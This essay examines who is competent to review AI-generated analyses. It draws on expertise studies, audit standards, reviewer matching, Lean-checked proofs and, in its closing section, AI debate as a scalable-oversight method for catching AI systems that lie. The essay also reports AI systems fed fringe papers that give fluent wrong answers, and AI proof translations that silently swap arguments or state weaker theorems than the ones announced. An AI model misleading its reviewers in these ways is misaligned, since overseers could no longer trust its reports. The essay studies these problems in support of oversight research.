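We can't use the 2015 game to decide between them, because its questions required explanations, not calculations. Collins did better on these questions than the neighbouring physicists, and only one of the two outside physicists could tell specialists from neighbours. But Collins's experience supports the reviewer on calculations. Collins and Evans mention that he once tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself and ended up in a heated dispute with the physicists. They call the attempt "futile and, perhaps, misguided".

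A reviewer who is fluent in a field but has never practiced it can probably check the claims in an AI-generated analysis that people can settle by argument. In the clinic report, that reviewer would be able to check the proposed cause, but the admission counts need someone who can work with the data.

### How fluency goes out of date

One question in the 2015 game concerned the Einstein Telescope, a proposed underground detector. Collins had to say which sources of noise being underground would reduce. He thought the main one was gravity gradients, small changes in the pull of gravity on the detector's mirrors. He said wind caused them by changing the density of the air, and that a shallow tunnel would be deep enough to avoid them. When he marked the physicists' answers, he concluded they had all got it wrong.

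After many inquiries, Collins discovered that his account had been correct ten years earlier. Since then, specialists had found that the wind had little effect. They had come to see tiny ripples in the earth's surface as the serious problem, and avoiding those would take a much deeper tunnel. Collins had missed the change because he now went to only about one meeting a year. He concludes that interactional expertise decays unless a person keeps mixing with the field.

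A reviewer like this would confidently reject a correct claim, which is a different harm from that done by a reviewer who knows too little to object. Avoiding the mistake didn't require immersion in the field, since Collins quotes a 2011 review article that names seismic surface waves as the main cause. A newcomer who had read the recent literature would have done better than a formerly fluent insider. An AI system that searches current papers could easily be more up to date than its reviewer, so a fluent reviewer who disagrees with it should look for a recent source before rejecting the claim.

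### Knowing whom to ignore

Collins found his technical gaps easy to repair, often with a short conversation, but it was harder to recover his sense of whom to take seriously. In the two days after LIGO first detected a gravitational wave, he saved 104 emails from 45 people in the project, and he roughly knew only 20 of them. He estimates that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. When he didn't know the sender, he often couldn't tell how much weight to give an argument.

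He and Weinel call this ability domain-specific discrimination, the non-technical expertise with which technical experts judge each other. Collins's standard example is a 1996 paper by Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field. Weber and a co-author reported that gamma-ray bursts, which are flashes of high-energy radiation from space, coincided with gravitational waves that Weber believed he had detected years before. This would have been a major discovery if true, but when Collins asked people in the field about the paper, he found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had by then lost his credibility with other physicists. A reader could not have learned this from the text. In 2015 Collins and his colleagues put the paper through the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server, and it passed.

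Collins and Thorne describe a related case, in which Collins sent physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of detectors. One of them called it "professionally done", but they all chose to ignore it. From their answers and his own knowledge of the field, Collins compiled eight reasons:

- Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
- Something about the style was off.
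- They had never heard of the journal.
- They had never heard of the author.
- They had never come across this article or anything similar by the same author.
- The author had few scientific achievements.
- The journal and the paper kept citing the same small circle of people.
- The paper's attack on relativity was long out of date.

Five of the eight concern the author or the journal, and these are of little use when the author is an AI system. Weber had a history in the field, but no AI system does, so "never heard of the author" applies equally to its best report and its worst. Style also helps less, because AI systems now write fluently about almost anything. The physicists could dismiss a fringe paper in minutes, but a reviewer of an AI-generated analysis has to read it and judge its content.

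Domain-specific discrimination still helps a reviewer judge the sources, because people wrote them. If an AI system cited Weber's 1996 paper as evidence, a reviewer from outside the field would find that the paper exists, appeared in a physics journal and supports the claim. An insider would see at once that it is poor evidence. An organisation can also build a track record for the AI system by checking a sample of its claims in each field, though it would have to start again when the developer releases a new version.

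An author's lack of reputation may even be an advantage, since nobody can dismiss an AI-generated proof over its author's personal connections. Insiders who judge by reputation can overlook good work by unknown people, and one of the physicists admitted to the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein".

### What fluency shows when the author is an AI system

In 2016, Collins wrote in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that fluent computer speech was still "a distant dream". According to Baum's (2020) review, a later book by Collins argued that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, could never produce human-level intelligence, especially in language. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) complained instead that language models presented fabrications as fluently as facts.

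An AI system that could pass an imitation game as a gravitational-wave physicist would be awkward for a theory that tests expertise through conversation, because it would seem to have interactional expertise and might be fit to review its own work. Collins and Evans had already told earlier critics that passing the game does not define interactional expertise. They care about the understanding that people acquire by immersion in a group's conversation. Collins and Thorne argue that language models lack this understanding because they learn from written text, while the judgements that keep fringe papers out of physics mostly pass from person to person in speech. They allow that a model might arrive at similar judgements from written sources alone.

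That seems to happen often. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked ChatGPT basic questions about two areas of physics, and the physicists among them gave most of its answers good marks. They then set up versions that treated a handful of fringe papers as authoritative. The answers from these versions were just as fluent but earned marks close to zero. The non-physicists on the team said they could not have told the difference without help, though this was their own impression and they did not test any lay readers. A similar problem could arise by accident if the insurer in the clinic example gave its AI system only the studies that the programme's vendor supplied.

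The team also asked a panel of AI systems to write up an impossible discovery, in which LIGO had observed a neutron star of 10 solar masses falling into a black hole of 1,000. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and only one or two of the systems pointed this out. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected a pair that heavy. Newer AI systems may do better. Collins, who set the question, has no physics degree, but a reviewer with his kind of fluency would have rejected the paper.

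### Whether insiders share blind spots

Someone can be fluent in a field that is wrong. On Collins's own account, a person can be an expert in astrology just as much as in astronomy. In the 2015 game, the specialists' opinions served as the answer key, so if they had all shared a mistaken belief, an answer that repeated it would have earned full marks. Goldman's guru example raises the same problem, since agreement among people who learned from each other adds little evidence. If everyone who evaluates a certain kind of health programme usually compares patients before and after it, a reviewer from that field may not object when an AI system does the same.

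Collins could reply that outsiders are usually worse at telling a neglected genius from a crank. In 1992 Weber wrote to his representatives in Congress that the expensive new detectors were a waste of money, because his theory implied that the cheaper instruments he favoured were sensitive enough. The politicians couldn't assess the physics. If they had sided with the lone dissenter, they would have cancelled the type of detector that succeeded in 2015. Collins concludes that decision-makers in a democracy have to rely on mainstream scientific institutions.

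Requiring fluency in the exact field is a sensible rule for politicians, who have to choose whom to believe, but a reviewer is trying to find errors. Adding someone who doesn't share the field's habits may help with that, such as the statistical reviewers some journals use.

### Experts outside their own field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) uses the word "trespassers" for experts who judge matters they aren't fluent in. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested such treatments and did not find the effects he had promised.

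Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Many questions are what he calls hybridized, meaning that they need evidence or skills from several fields. Whether the clinic's programme caused the fall in admissions is a hybridized question, because answering it takes knowledge of both research design and how such patients' health changes over time. A clinician who answers it alone may be trespassing, or judging matters outside their expertise, without noticing.

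Experts who judge questions outside their own field, whom Ballantyne calls trespassers, can defend themselves in several ways. They might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but they would need to understand that field, or ask someone who does, to know this. They might say that their own evidence already settles the question, but then it is unclear why experts still disagree about it. Ballantyne expects most of them to say that their skills carry over to the other field.

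Research on learning gives this last defence only modest support. In one study that Ballantyne describes, school students and professional historians tried to reconstruct a battle of the American Revolution from conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, followed by historians of other periods and places, and then the students. So general training does help, as the Physics World reviewer maintained. But Ballantyne stresses that skills carry over less well the further people move from where they learned them, and that people who know little about a subject tend not to realise how little they know. He therefore advises trespassers to learn the other field or to be less confident.

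In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith objects to the idea of trespassing and asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The question is fair, since a profession could use the charge of trespassing to keep critics out. Ballantyne's definition offers some protection against this because he defines a field by its questions rather than its departments or licences, so an outsider who has the evidence and skills to answer a question isn't trespassing.

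Fluency in "the exact field" is also hard to require when a question spans several fields. According to a review of *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist, the theory makes sense when one specialty is clearly the relevant one, but fits less well when several compete. The clinic report draws on medicine, statistics, programming and economics. Hardly anyone is fluent in all four, and Collins needed years of immersion to become fluent in one field.

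Ballantyne suspects that people have to trespass, or make judgments outside their own field, to answer most important questions, and suggests not doing it alone. A colleague from the other field can say whether an answer sounds right. But the trespasser then has to choose that colleague, which raises Goldman's problem of how a novice can choose an expert.

Reviewers can at least make clear where their expertise ends. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, describes the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's proposal that experts who speak outside their field should say so whenever listeners might take their words for expert testimony. Approving a report is such a case, because readers will assume that the approval covers every claim. Ballantyne also allows experts to make conditional statements. A clinician could write that if the programme reduced admissions, better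 control of medicines is a plausible cause, and let a statistician judge whether the programme did reduce them.

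## The view that each claim should go to a different kind of checker

Supporters of the third view would list the clinic report's claims and send each one to whoever can check it best, since hardly anyone is fluent in every field the report draws on. A clinician who says "if the programme reduced admissions" and leaves the rest to a statistician has already begun to divide the report in this way.

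For some claims, the best checker may be a non-expert or a computer. A library assistant could have caught the nonexistent books that Deloitte cited, and a computer can re-run code more reliably than a person can read it. If non-specialists and computers check those claims, specialists have more time for the ones that need them. If the approval also records who checked what, readers learn more than they would from a single signature. Managers who know that a statistician examined the comparison but nobody looked at the code can tell which numbers to doubt.

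### How auditors use specialists

Financial auditors already work this way, because company accounts contain figures that accountants can't check alone. An insurance company's accounts, for example, include an estimate of future claims, which takes an actuary to judge. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its *AS 1210* covers specialists whom an audit firm hires from outside and defines a specialist as someone with special skill in a field other than accounting or auditing.

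Before using a specialist, the partner in charge of the audit has to consider that person's licence in the field, their reputation, and their experience with the type of work. A licence alone is not enough, because the experience has to be in the right specialty within the field. If the specialist's knowledge or skill is insufficient, the auditors should not use the work. The auditors also have to look for financial or family ties between the specialist and the company.

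The partner and the specialist then agree on and record who will test the data, who will evaluate the assumptions and who will evaluate the methods. An insurer would need the same agreement for the clinic report, because a statistician asked to "look at the numbers" could easily assume that somebody else has checked how the AI system extracted them.

When the specialist reports, the partner compares the findings with the other evidence and with what the team knows about the company. If the findings conflict with either, or if the report has disclaimers that limit its use, someone usually has to do more work. How closely the partner reviews the specialist's work depends on its importance to the audit, the risk of a serious misstatement and the specialist's skill.

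AS 1210 is much more specific than the EU's AI Act, which leaves employers to decide what "competence" means. It describes what auditors should do but gives no figures on how many errors they and their specialists catch. The PCAOB replaced the previous version for fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2020, after its inspectors had seen firms use specialists in quite different ways. The regulator warned that auditors who oversee a specialist poorly may miss a material misstatement.

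### Matching reviewers to papers

An auditor can choose specialists one at a time. The largest AI conferences receive more than ten thousand papers per round, so many use software to match them with reviewers. The software first gives every pair of a reviewer *r* and a paper *p* a similarity score *s*(*r*, *p*), which estimates how well the reviewer's expertise fits the paper. It then typically looks for the assignment with the highest total similarity:

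maximise Σ *s*(*r*, *p*) · *x*(*r*, *p*)

Here *x*(*r*, *p*) is 1 if reviewer *r* gets paper *p* and 0 if not. Each paper must get a fixed number of reviewers, and no reviewer may get more than a set number of papers.

Software that maximizes the total similarity between reviewers and reports can assign a report to someone with no relevant expertise. Suppose Ana and Ben must review one report each. Ana's similarity is 0.9 for the first report and 0.4 for the second, while Ben's is 0.4 for the first and 0 for the second. The software gives Ana the first report and Ben the second because that totals 0.9, while the reverse totals 0.8. But the reverse would give each report a reviewer who knows something about it. Researchers have proposed fairer objectives to prevent such mismatches.

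The similarity score usually comes from the reviewer's past papers. The widely used Toronto Paper Matching System compares words and gives more weight to those that are frequent in one paper but rare in others. Newer programs such as SPECTER use a language model trained on citations to turn each paper into a list of numbers, then measure how close the lists are. Reviewers can often correct the result by bidding for papers they want to review.

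In *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023) tested how often such scores are wrong. They asked 58 computer scientists to recall papers they had read in the past year and rate their own expertise in reviewing each one from 1 ("not qualified") to 5, which produced 477 ratings. They then gave several programs a scientist's publication list and two of the papers that scientist had rated, and checked whether the programs gave a higher score to the paper the scientist felt more qualified to review.

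In the easy cases, the scientist had given one paper at least 4 and the other at most 2, yet the programs chose the wrong paper 12–30% of the time. When both ratings were at least 4 but not equal, the error rate was 36–43%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. One likely source of error is vocabulary that different fields share. In their instructions, Stelmakh and colleagues gave the example of a paper on how information spreads through social networks, which a simple program might send to an expert in information theory, a different subject. The Toronto system's accuracy rose from 80% to 84% on the easy pairs and from 62% to 64% on the hard ones when it used the full text of papers instead of only titles and abstracts, though the sample is too small to be sure of gains that size.

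Programs have improved since then. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RATE*, collected 1,055 new self-ratings for AI papers from 2024 and 2025. Their program summarises all of a reviewer's recent work because, they note, a single co-authored paper outside the reviewer's specialty can mislead programs that look for the closest match. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, had an AI system list the kinds of expertise each paper requires, with one or two marked as essential. With easy and hard pairs counted together, their program correctly ordered 81.6% of the pairs in the 2023 dataset, compared with 71.9% for the Toronto system. It correctly ordered 75–77% of the pairs in the newer dataset.

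Someone dividing up the clinic report needs the list of required expertise. Yang and colleagues give the example of a paper that proposes a new training algorithm and tests it on standard benchmarks. An expert on the benchmarks and an expert on optimisation could have the same overall similarity to the paper, but only the optimisation expert is in a good position to judge the algorithm. *Beyond Paper-to-Paper* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a reviewer who does theory publishes on the right topic, but the paper needs someone who can evaluate experiments. For the same reason, a cardiologist with many papers on heart failure could be a poor match for the statistics of a heart failure study.

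Managers who ask a chatbot directly whether a proposed reviewer is suitable may find that it approves almost everyone, as one general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-Plus, did when Yang and colleagues tested it. The model approved 96% of the reviewers who considered themselves well qualified, but about half of all the reviewers it approved did not consider themselves well qualified. Models were more selective when asked to list the required expertise first and then look for evidence of it in the reviewer's papers.

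A program of this kind would solve only part of the problem, even if it worked perfectly. MERIT accepts a reviewer who covers one essential kind of expertise and at least one other, which can leave the rest of the list uncovered. To divide a report, an organisation needs a team whose members together cover the whole list, and some assignment methods do aim to cover topics in this way. The ratings also record only how qualified researchers think they are. None of these experiments measured how many errors the matched reviewers caught.

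### Deciding which claims need a person

If a report contains hundreds of claims, sending every one to an expert is too expensive. A branch of machine learning called learning to defer studies when to accept an AI system's answer and when to pass the case to a person. Developers use past cases with known answers to estimate how often the AI system and the person are right about each kind of case. If several experts are available, the system also has to choose one. It can compare the options by their expected cost, which is the chance of a wrong answer times the cost of that error, plus the expert's fee.

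Suppose the AI system is wrong on 20% of claims about medication errors, a clinician on 10% and a statistician on 25%, and either expert charges $150 per claim. If a wrong answer costs the insurer $1,000, the expected cost is $200 if it accepts the AI system's answer, $250 if it asks the clinician and $400 if it asks the statistician, so it should accept the answer. If a wrong answer costs $5,000, the expected costs become $1,000, $650 and $1,400, so the insurer should ask the clinician.

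The arithmetic is simple, but the error rates are hard to get. An insurer would need many old claims for which it had answers from the AI system, the clinician and the statistician, and had later found out which answers were right. As with reviewers' track records, few organisations have collected this data.

Most research on learning to defer passes the whole decision to a person or keeps the whole decision with the machine. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, split the decision into parts. In their model an AI system assesses every part cheaply, and a person can assess only a few. The aim is to pick the parts where the person's assessment will most improve the final decision. In the simplest version of the model, the value of having a person check part *j* is

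*β*ⱼ² × *V*ⱼ

*V*ⱼ measures how much the person's assessment could still vary once the AI system's assessments are known, and *β*ⱼ measures how strongly that variation affects the decision. In the clinic report, the AI system might be twice as uncertain about the details of the published trial (*V* = 4) as about whether the programme caused the fall (*V* = 2). But the decision to extend the programme depends much more on the cause (*β* = 3) than on the trial (*β* = 0.5). With these invented figures, checking the cause is worth 18 and checking the trial is worth 1.

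Tan and colleagues tested the model on about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2019 and 2021. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as novelty and the rigour of the evidence, and tried to predict the average score reviewers gave each paper. When they asked GPT-5-mini for a score, it was off by 1.91 points on average. A statistical model that used the AI system's ratings of the ten aspects was off by about 0.7. Adding the human assessment of one well-chosen aspect reduced this to less than 0.55. With the two GPT models they tested, human assessments of two or three aspects were usually enough to match a prediction based on human assessments of all ten. With a weaker Gemini model, it took four or five.

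They also tried sending people to the aspects where the AI system and the reviewers were likely to disagree most. This worked less well than rules based on the formula, because people can disagree with an AI system about things that hardly affect the decision. Similarly, a reviewer of the clinic report who looks only for what AI systems get wrong most often could spend the whole day checking citations, even if they hardly affect the decision.

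The experiment probably makes partial review look easier than it is. The researchers used an AI system to extract the individual aspects from finished reviews, written by people who could read the whole paper. A reviewer who sees only one part may judge it less well. The model also treats every human assessment as correct, so it can show that the causal claim needs a person, but not whether that person should be a statistician or a clinician.

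### What a second reviewer adds

This invented example shows how much the choice of reviewer can matter. Suppose the clinic report makes four claims, one each about its sources, code, statistics and clinical interpretation, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. Without review, the expected number of errors is 0.4 per report. The table shows how many remain if the reviewers work independently and each reads everything.

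| Claim | Clinician catches | Statistician catches | Errors left after one clinician | Errors left after two clinicians | Errors left after one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 30% | 30% | 0.070 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Code | 10% | 60% | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Statistics | 20% | 70% | 0.080 | 0.064 | 0.024 |
| Clinical interpretation | 70% | 10% | 0.030 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| *Total* | | | *0.27* | *0.20* | *0.14* |

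For each claim, the calculation multiplies the 10% chance of an error by the chance that every reviewer misses it. For example, two clinicians both miss an error in the code 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, while a clinician and a statistician both miss it 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the time. Adding a second clinician reduces the expected number of missed errors by 0.07, while adding a statistician reduces it by 0.13, about twice as much.

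Two statisticians would leave 0.16, nearly as good as one of each. So in this example most of the benefit comes from having at least one statistician, but different detection rates would give a different answer. Trials of statistical reviewers at medical journals are a better guide to the real rates.

Dividing the claims also saves work. If each claim goes only to whichever of the two reviewers is better at checking it, 0.17 errors remain. That is fewer than when two clinicians each read the entire report, and it takes half as many checks. Both experts are poor at checking sources, so the insurer could give that claim to an assistant who looks up every reference and catches, say, 90% of the errors. The total then falls to 0.11, which is lower than when the clinician and the statistician both read everything.

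The figure for two clinicians is probably too low, because it assumes that their mistakes are independent. Clinicians who trained in similar places tend to miss the same errors. Perhaps a clinician catches 20% of statistical errors because medical schools teach students to recognise one in five common errors. A second clinician would then catch the same fifth and add nothing on that claim. If this were true of all four claims, two clinicians would leave 0.27 errors, as many as one.

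The general formula shows the cases in between. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With a correlation of 0.5 on every claim, two clinicians leave 0.24 errors, about halfway between the two extremes. Goldman's point about the guru's followers applies to detection rates as well. A clinician and a statistician can also miss the same errors, because some are hard for anyone to see, so 0.14 is also optimistic. But their training overlaps less than that of two clinicians, so the statistician's advantage over a second clinician is probably larger than in the table.

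### Mathematical proofs that a computer checks

AI-written mathematics is now the clearest real example of divided checking. Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013, checks proofs written in a special programming language by testing whether every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this addresses a bottleneck of trust in mathematics, where nobody can personally verify every result they rely on.

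Some companies build this division into their work. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes the process at Axiom. Researchers give its AI system a problem in ordinary language, and the system translates the problem into Lean and looks for a proof. A separate checker then verifies each step, and mathematicians write an explanation for human readers.

Lean can check a theorem's proof but not whether the theorem is the one people care about, so a person has to confirm that the statement in code means the same as the statement in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easy it is to get this wrong with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line version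 in Lean that looks right but is false, because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, including 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it, so people would discover the mistake. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof. Readers would then see a verified proof of a less interesting theorem than the one in the headline.

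In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an AI system, about 45% of them with Lean code. It has since retracted three papers, none with Lean code, over a sign error. But for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, according to the Xena post, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, paper 194 announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is instead Corollary 5.4, which the post describes as an impressive result but not the headline one.

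OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could have concluded that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture. That reader would have had false assurance even though the checker made no mistake.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually tell whether a short statement is right by reading it, but long ones are much harder to check. Axiom has used its system to prove the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, and the definitions behind the Lean statement take up about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's system had proved it, presumably because a garbled definition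 would have made the theorem false.

A newer case also depends on which claims the checker covered. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, which roughly means that calculus works differently on them. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). One example is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also say that there are infinitely many such spaces, which a proof about one of them does not establish.

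A written proof may need its own reviewer even when the theorem in code is the right one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They argue that the Lean proof does not match the written one. An AI system that translates a proof succeeds if Lean accepts the result, so it can replace a faulty step with a different argument. The theorem is then proved, but mathematicians who study the written version may learn an argument that doesn't work. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, although this doesn't establish how often translations go wrong.

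Lean is software and can contain bugs. Its creator writes in de Moura (2026), *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, that AI agents have become very good at finding them, so users can now recheck a proof with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that its checking method is sound, but a fault in Lean's compiler could still affect it. The developers translated it into another programming language, Rust, because the Rust compiler is very unlikely to have the same fault. It makes sense to add a statistician instead of another clinician for the same reason, because the second checker then has different weaknesses from the first.

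Most analyses have no equivalent of Lean for their main conclusion, but some parts of the clinic report allow a similar division. A computer can re-run the code and confirm that it produces 800 and 560. Someone who knows hospital data then has to confirm that "admission" means the same thing in both counts.

### Errors between the parts

The main objection to dividing an analysis is that some errors do not belong to any part. Suppose 40 of the clinic's 400 patients died in the year after joining, on average halfway through it. The code correctly counts the admissions in every patient's record, so the programmer approves it. The clinician knows that patients this ill often die within a year, but is only checking whether nurses can prevent medication errors. The statistician receives two yearly totals for 400 patients and has no reason to think that some patients were alive for only part of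 the second year.

The patients averaged two admissions each in the year before joining. At that rate, the 40 who died would have had about 40 more admissions if they had lived, so their deaths explain about 40 of the 240 admissions the programme supposedly prevented. Any of the three reviewers could have understood this error, but none had both facts needed to see it.

Adding this kind of error to the earlier example can reverse its result. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the parts don't fit together, and each person who reads the whole report has a 50% chance of noticing. Two clinicians who both read everything then miss an average of 0.23 errors. If each of the four claims instead goes to the clinician or the statistician, whichever is better at checking it, they miss an average of 0.27, because neither checks whether the claims fit together.

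Lean mostly avoids this problem within a proof. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that a mathematician can design a project like a programme manager, while people around the world fill in the holes. They don't need to know or trust each other, because Lean checks that each piece proves exactly what the next piece uses. Reviewers of the clinic report have no such program, and they may not notice that they mean different things by "patients" or "admissions".

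Someone also has to list the claims, and nobody will be assigned to check an assumption that is left off the list. For example, the clinic report depends on the unstated assumption that all 400 patients survived the year. If the AI system that wrote the report also makes the list, it may well leave out the same assumptions.

Supporters of division reply that one person should be responsible for the whole, as the partner in charge is in an audit. AS 1210 requires the audit team to coordinate the specialist's work with everyone else's and check that the findings are consistent with the other evidence. An insurer could likewise have one reviewer read the entire clinic report and ask each specialist what they had assumed about the other parts. In the invented example, adding someone who notices half of the errors between the parts reduces the total from 0.27 to 0.22, slightly below the figure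 for two clinicians.

That person will often know less than the specialists. In *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025), quoted by CFO Dive, PCAOB staff warned that auditors may not see all of a specialist's work or know enough to follow it. The report is staff guidance, not a rule. A coordinator who can't follow the statistician's reasoning has to take the conclusion on trust, as Goldman's novice does.

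Much of the coordinator's work doesn't require following all of that reasoning, though. A careful reader can check that every part of the report uses the same definition of an admission, that the number of patients stays the same from page to page, and that the summary keeps any conditions a specialist attached to a claim. The coordinator doesn't need advanced statistics to ask the programmer what happens to patients who die, but does need to think of the question. Collins could think to ask Barish about power recycling because he was fluent in the field. The coordinator may therefore need some fluency in each field involved, though much less than the specialists who check the individual claims.

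## The view that a non-expert can judge with the right procedure

Dividing a report among specialists works only if someone can check each part. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that once AI is advanced enough, a question may need deeper expertise than any human has. AI systems have already proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Researchers in scalable oversight therefore ask what a weaker judge (the person who picks between answers) can verify with help, rather than look for an expert who matches the AI system.

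*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the idea with the board game Go. If a program that plays better than any human recommends a move, only a player about as strong as the program can tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of the program can answer with a countermove, and the two copies can play the game to the end. A novice can then count the score, and the winner was probably right about the move.

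### How debate works

Debate applies the same idea to questions in ordinary language:

1. Two AI systems receive a question.
2. Each states its answer. They are free to give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each tries only to win.

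In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport or compare every advantage of the two places. If the first system had a better objection, it would presumably have used it, so one line of argument is evidence about all the others. This assumes that both systems are good at choosing their arguments.

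It also assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that only experiments can show where it holds.

Debate was designed mainly for training. A system that keeps losing when it lies should learn to be honest, and it can then answer questions without a debate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes training from using such a procedure to catch false answers as people receive them, which is what a reviewer needs.

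Reviewers also usually hear from one AI system rather than two. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this is closer to consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. For this case, the paper proposes accepting an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on the chance that a false claim gets through. If that limit is one in four and the checks are independent, a false claim has at most a 1 in 64 chance of passing three of them, however persuasive the system is.

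### Narrowing a dispute to one line

Suppose two AI systems count the hospital admissions that the clinic's 400 patients had in the year after joining. System A gives 560 and System B gives 563, and the judge has no time to read 400 records. A must give separate counts for patients 1–200 and 201–400 that add up to 560. B marks one count as wrong, A splits that group in the same way, and they continue until one patient is left.

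| Patients in dispute | A's count | B's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–400 | 560 | 563 |
| 1–200 | 290 | 293 |
| 101–200 | 150 | 153 |
| 101–150 | 71 | 74 |
| … | … | … |
| 136–137 | 3 | 6 |
| 137 | 2 | 5 |

After nine splits, the judge opens the record of patient 137, finds five admissions and declares B the winner. If A's total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts must be wrong, so B can always point to a wrong count. If A's total is right and A stays honest, B can only lead the judge to a record that confirms A's count. Either way, the judge does nine additions and reads one record. A million patients would require 20 splits.

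Irving and colleagues describe a similar procedure for counting the prime numbers below a very large number. The judge adds and subtracts along the way and tests only one number at the end.

### What the complexity result assumes

Complexity theory classifies questions by the time or memory a computer needs to answer them. Irving and colleagues use it to work out how far debate could extend a judge's reach. They replace the human with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The range of questions that *H* can settle then depends on the help it gets:

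| Help for the judge | The answer to question *q* is yes if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) accepts | P |
| One system offers evidence *x* | some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) accept | NP |
| A second system offers an objection *y* | some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accept for every *y* | Σ₂P |
| The systems alternate for polynomially many turns | the first system can win whatever the second does | PSPACE |

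PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP. It includes the prime-counting problem and perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate gives the right answer.

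Optimal play may require unlimited computing power, which no real system has. The theorem's judge is weak only in being slow. It makes no mistakes in applying the rules that settle the last step, and a different judge may be chosen to suit each problem. An insurer can't choose a judge this way, and if it could, it would already have solved the problem of finding the right reviewer. Irving and colleagues treat the result as an analogy.

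*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds that AI's advantage over people probably comes more from facts about the world that people haven't learned than from computation. Similarly, clinicians have an advantage over the insurer's managers because they have seen many more patients, not because they calculate faster.

### What the judge still has to know

The judge needs some knowledge even to settle the dispute over patient 137. If three of the five stays were nights under observation in the emergency department, the judge has to know whether the insurer counts those as admissions. Debate reduces what the judge must know to whatever settles the last disputed step, which can be a little or a lot depending on the dispute.

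A non-expert can sometimes judge a dispute by logic alone. Irving and colleagues imagine two systems debating a proof thousands of pages long. One claims that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake, and the argument narrows to whether a mathematical object, the free functor, is unique. Both systems accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this, because a system might slip in a step that only looks logical.

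A debate could catch the error that the specialists missed in the clinic report, which was failing to account for the deaths of 40 of the 400 patients during the second year. System A defends the claim that the programme prevented 240 admissions. System B objects that some of the patients had died and could no longer be admitted, and A replies that too few died to matter. B then points to 40 records with a date of death in that year, which the judge can count without knowing any medicine or statistics.

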